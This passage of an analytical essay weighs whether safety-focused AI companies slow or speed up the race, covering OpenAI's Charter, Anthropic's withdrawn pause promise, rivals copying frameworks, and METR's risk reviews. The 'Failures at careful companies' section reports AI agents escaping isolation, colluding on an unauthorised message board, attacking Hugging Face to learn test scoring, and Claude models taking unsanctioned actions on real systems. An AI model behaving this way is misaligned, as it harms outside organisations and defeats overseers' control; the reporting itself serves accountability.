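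The companies would have to agree on when to stop and have a way to check that everyone had stopped. A common measure of progress would help, and InfoQ reports that on 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed perplexity, the measure that Zarkesh praised OpenAI for publishing. The companies would also need permission, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei admits that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support".

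Somebody would have to decide which companies count as careful, and those left out would have strong reason to keep racing. The public might also distrust the group. When OpenAI published its own safety principles hours after Amodei's November essay, one commenter quoted by InfoQ wrote that neither company wanted to compete with Google, open-source developers or China before becoming a federally protected monopoly.

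So a shared lead answers part of CA23's objection but only a little of Buterin's. To Beijing, a pause among American companies that ended just before Chinese companies caught up would look like an American attempt to win. Including Chinese companies would address that concern. It would also fit Anthropic's own proposal, which an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes as a verified, simultaneous pause by leading laboratories in several countries, including the United States and China. But once everyone near the frontier has joined, the group has no close competitors left to lead, and the companies are carrying out Plan A.

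## What the companies promised and what they have done

Every plan in which a careful company gives up its lead for safety depends on the company actually doing so. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in writing to stop under certain conditions, and enough has happened since to compare their behaviour with those promises. Their record is also evidence of whether rivals copy a careful company's good practices, and of how much such a company speeds up the field.

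### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In April 2018 OpenAI published a Charter, which still stands. In it, the company warned that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

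Few companies have promised in writing to help a competitor win, as OpenAI has. But OpenAI alone decides which projects are value-aligned and how close they are to building AGI, and the next principle in the Charter gives it a reason to keep competing: OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since policy work and safety advocacy wouldn't be enough.

OpenAI has never announced that the clause applies to anyone. It perhaps came closest in November 2023, when, according to press reports, the board that had just fired Sam Altman asked Dario Amodei about merging the two companies, and he declined. Anthropic is still the obvious candidate. Anyone at OpenAI who thinks that Anthropic is careful and has a better-than-even chance of reaching AGI by the end of 2028 should ask whether the promise now applies. OpenAI could answer that it is just as close itself, so Anthropic isn't about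 to reach AGI "before we do". That is a fair reading of the clause while the two companies are roughly level, but it means the promise binds OpenAI only once it has clearly fallen behind and would have the least to give up.

The clause survived OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. According to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, the company's mission statement no longer contained the word "safely" after the restructuring. This may matter less than it seems, because the Charter's own statement of the mission never contained the word.

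### Anthropic's promise to halt

Anthropic's promise was more specific. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023 and sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how much harm they could do. The best models at the time were at level 2. A level 3 model would either make catastrophic misuse substantially more likely or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each level required safeguards, and Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't provide them.

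Under the policy, Anthropic would test its models after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, and also every three months. The tests were designed to give a warning slightly before a model reached the next level. If a model triggered the warning and the next level's safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would stop training while it worked out how dangerous the model was. If the model had already passed the threshold for the next level, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

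Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed for loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe, but only after consulting governments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the next major version, still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

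On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The company now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations by itself.

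In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons. Thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. For instance, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower laboratory trials finished only after stronger models had come out. The American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, which called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

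That last reason is candid, but it is an odd one for dropping a promise to halt, because the 2023 promise covered exactly the situation in which Anthropic could build a model but not the safeguards. The company deserves some credit for not keeping the promise in name only by making the higher standards easy to meet. Still, it had accepted an argument close to the one it ruled out in 2023. Back then, it had in mind something like a reckless rogue state as grounds for loosening the rules, but by 2026 it treated the prospect of ordinary competition as sufficient.

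Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated for the change, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake in the first place. Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made them. Defenders also point out, correctly, that the board could approve a new version of the policy whenever it liked. But a promise that a company can rewrite is worth something only if rewriting it is painful, and Anthropic presumably gained some trust from this one while it lasted.

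Anthropic still has two conditional promises to delay. The first applies if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon match a model able to speed up research dramatically. The second applies if it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards. While several companies are months apart and guard their secrets, Anthropic is unlikely to get either kind of evidence. In April it added that it might pause in other cases too, and in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. The 2026 governance commitments don't include the old promise to plan finances for a pause. Anthropic now has $500 billion in deals for computing power, which would make a long pause much harder to afford.

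Anthropic's changelog records when its rules changed. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. On 14 May it decided that level 3 security needn't stop sophisticated insiders, the kind of thief William Saunders had worried about at OpenAI. It put level 3 into effect later that month. On 8 July 2026 it clarified that its threshold for automated AI research would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

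Anthropic gave a reasonable explanation for each change, and it tightened other rules. In April 2026, for example, it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, the power to approve outside reviewers. But a rule can't do much to restrain a company that tends to revise it just before it would apply.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, though no published rule required it to. Lotz reported that the main aims were to secure the company's model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that Amodei said the company would postpone the run further if needed.

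This is close to what the 2023 policy required, which was security before training. So Anthropic has acted in the spirit of its old promise nine months after withdrawing it, though it had to give something up to do so. That counts against the cynical view that it dropped the promise to avoid ever slowing down. OpenAI's two-week halt in August was also voluntary, but the company began training a much more powerful model soon afterwards.

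The weakness of Anthropic's delay is that the company chose how long it would last and hasn't committed to a standard outsiders could use to decide whether the work is finished. The 2023 policy would have kept training stopped until the safeguards were in place, however long that took.

### What rivals copied

The race-to-the-top theory predicts that a leading company's good practices will spread. Anthropic hoped in 2023 that its scaling policy would become a standard across frontier companies, and something like that happened. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports that 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks and that these frameworks served as a foundation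 for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Those laws are the best single piece of evidence for Anthropic's strategy, because they made part of a voluntary policy compulsory for its rivals.

Anthropic wasn't the only influence. It credited the idea to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and to ARC Evals, the non-profit now called METR, which was promoting such policies to the whole industry. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks within nine months. Google DeepMind released its own four days before that summit opened. OpenAI and Google would probably have published something similar without Anthropic, though perhaps later and with less in it.

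The Seoul promise also included a clause much like Anthropic's promise to halt. A company would not develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the model's risks below the thresholds the company had set. On paper, even the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy had spread to its main rivals. But in April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later Anthropic gave up its own unconditional promise for a similar reason. Weaker practices can therefore spread too, and here the more careful company moved towards its rival.

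The second practice is letting outside evaluators work inside a company. Amodei committed Anthropic to it on 12 September 2026. On 15 October the company's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

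OpenAI followed Anthropic's announcement within about a month, and with more organisations. That was probably too soon to be explained by Amodei's hiring mechanism, in which candidates tell a company why they turned it down. A public challenge from a rival seems a more likely explanation, as do several events unrelated to Anthropic's example. OpenAI needed to rebuild trust after the break-in at Hugging Face, which METR had already investigated. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for similar steps in September. And METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in which METR assessed the risk from AI agents working inside the companies.

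METR builds no frontier models, yet it played a large part in both practices. This weakens the claim that a careful organisation has to be at the frontier to improve what happens there. Anthropic's contribution was to go first. METR couldn't have done that, and it mattered because each company fears being the only one to restrict itself. Nobody knows whether a company slightly behind the leaders would have had the same effect by going first.

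### Whether taking part sped up the field

Anthropic's founders influenced the pace of AI before Anthropic existed. Some critics call its early researchers "moderate accelerationists", because they repeatedly chose to speed AI up and gave safety as the reason. Much of the evidence comes from *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI by the journalist Karen Hao. She reports that Dario Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when researchers still considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred smaller steps, but Amodei argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible, delay releasing the model, and use the lead to make it safe, much as in Plan C.

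The lead didn't last. In January 2020 Amodei and several other future founders of Anthropic published the scaling laws, which gave every competitor a reason to build bigger models, and in June OpenAI began to let outside developers use GPT-3. GPT-3 seems to have persuaded researchers more often than it changed company budgets. DeepMind did put more resources into language models. But when Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI research, wanted to pool the company's computers for one giant model, executives turned him down. Meta's researchers asked for more resources and were also turned down. Chinese technology companies treated large language models as one interesting project among several.

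OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 changed technology companies' budgets. Within weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a competing chatbot in February 2023 and merged its two AI laboratories in April. Satya Nadella, who runs OpenAI's main investor, Microsoft, said of Google that February, "I want people to know that we made them dance." Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent about $32 billion on buildings and equipment in 2023, $53 billion in 2024 and $91 billion in 2025. Not all of this was for AI, and spending hardly rose in the first year, but it is hard to believe that it would have grown so fast without ChatGPT. According to Hao, Chinese investors also began to pay for very large models only after ChatGPT had convinced them that they could get their money back.

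Anthropic's defenders can answer that it had trained the first Claude months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and held Claude back, giving up the chance to be first. But Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried ChatGPT out after hearing that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic helped start the rush merely by being a plausible competitor.

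Another defence is that the founders only sped up what would have happened anyway. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind all these models, and by the end of 2021 organisations in several countries had trained models at least as large as GPT-3. But most of them were following GPT-3's example, so their speed is weak evidence of what they would have done without it.

Christiano, who had worked with Amodei on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gave a subtler reply in 2023. He argued that holding back the method, which helped make ChatGPT so easy to use, would have slowed progress for a while and then made it more abrupt, once people discovered how much existing models could do. Critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. If Christiano is right, it brought AGI itself forward by much less. In the earlier invented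 example, a developer that brought AGI forward by more than 19 months did more harm than good, so this disagreement could determine whether OpenAI did too.

Anthropic's later products offer some evidence too, because their dates are public.

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for catastrophic risks | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| AI that operates a computer by itself | October 2024 | January 2025 | December 2024 |
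| Coding agent for the command line | February 2025 | April 2025 | June 2025 |

OpenAI and Google may already have been planning their own safety frameworks, and their own agents may have been well under way. But if the first row is proof that Anthropic raises its rivals' safety standards, the other two are equally good proof that it speeds up their AI development.

Anthropic also drew money into the field. Six days after Anthropic's promise to halt took effect, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in the company. Some of that money might otherwise have gone to a rival or into Amazon's own models, so the field may have gained less than the full amount. Still, Anthropic gave investors a strong alternative to OpenAI.

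Shaya Zarkesh's testimony that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the race fits this evidence. Together, the evidence makes it very likely that both companies sped up the field, but it isn't enough to estimate reliably by how many months. Amodei's case doesn't depend on there having been no acceleration, since he already accepts that being ahead speeds up the field.

### Failures at careful companies

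OpenAI's founders wanted a safety-first company to build AGI before a careless one did. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have acted mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

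Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four smaller incidents, in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems. An evaluation partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some relevant transcripts, and Anthropic found the fourth case in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as bad.

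According to Nathan Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthropic sent Congress a letter blaming these incidents on the misconfiguration rather than on misaligned goals, and later walked it back. A mistaken connection can't explain the incident at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately enabled internet access. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. The safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off, so these runs show what the model was inclined to do without them, not how often customers would see such behaviour.

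Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks luck is part of the reason Anthropic hasn't had an incident as severe as OpenAI's. If he is right, the gap between the two companies' records is poor evidence that Anthropic is much more careful.

### METR's judgement of the present risk

Anthropic publishes its own risk assessments. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for people who work in cybersecurity, notes that the company raised its rating of the risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had failed to notice a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

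On 20 October METR published an outside opinion. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

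Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claimed both that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. METR mostly accepted the first argument, which rests on the models' weakness. Anthropic had expected to depend on that argument at first, and wrote in its February policy that an early case for safety might "rely heavily on capability limitations". But the argument gets weaker with each more capable model Anthropic builds. The case for careful developers can succeed only if alignment and safeguards become the main reason for confidence before the models can do great harm.

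METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) suggests that there may not be much time. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but it thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had revised its definition of the threshold a week before that date.

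*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, isn't properly independent, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares an office with some of them. When Joe Benton backed Jacob Coxon's account in September, he had already left Anthropic's safety team and was about to join METR. An auditor with such ties to a client would have to stand aside. But METR has published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked. The October review was lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither.

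### Evidence that outsiders don't have

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November alongside METR's second review, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". This may well be true, and a company that wants to avoid speeding up the race should keep such information secret. But the redactions leave the public unable to check how fast Anthropic is going. Even METR and Anthropic's researchers, who saw the evidence, were very unsure how to interpret it.

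Outsiders also can't see why rivals copied Anthropic. Amodei's account of the race to the top would be much stronger if OpenAI's internal messages showed that managers adopted a safety practice because they were losing job candidates over it. Elon Musk's lawsuit made OpenAI's founding emails public, and California's lawsuit might expose later decisions in the same way. Messages about release dates would be just as useful, because they could show whether an Anthropic product made OpenAI hurry.

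The hardest test of a promise to stop would come if a company's own evaluators clearly found a model too dangerous while a rival was about to overtake the company. No company has yet faced that test, and Anthropic withdrew its promise without having faced it. The closest case is the safeguards Anthropic applied in May 2025, but it could apply those and still release the model.

No one can know what the field would have looked like without OpenAI or Anthropic. But Anthropic's six-week delay could be a small experiment in how competitors respond when one company slows down, if anyone collects the data. OpenAI and Google may use the time to catch up, delay their own training runs, or ignore the delay. Companies don't usually announce when a training run begins, but the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI could record the dates.
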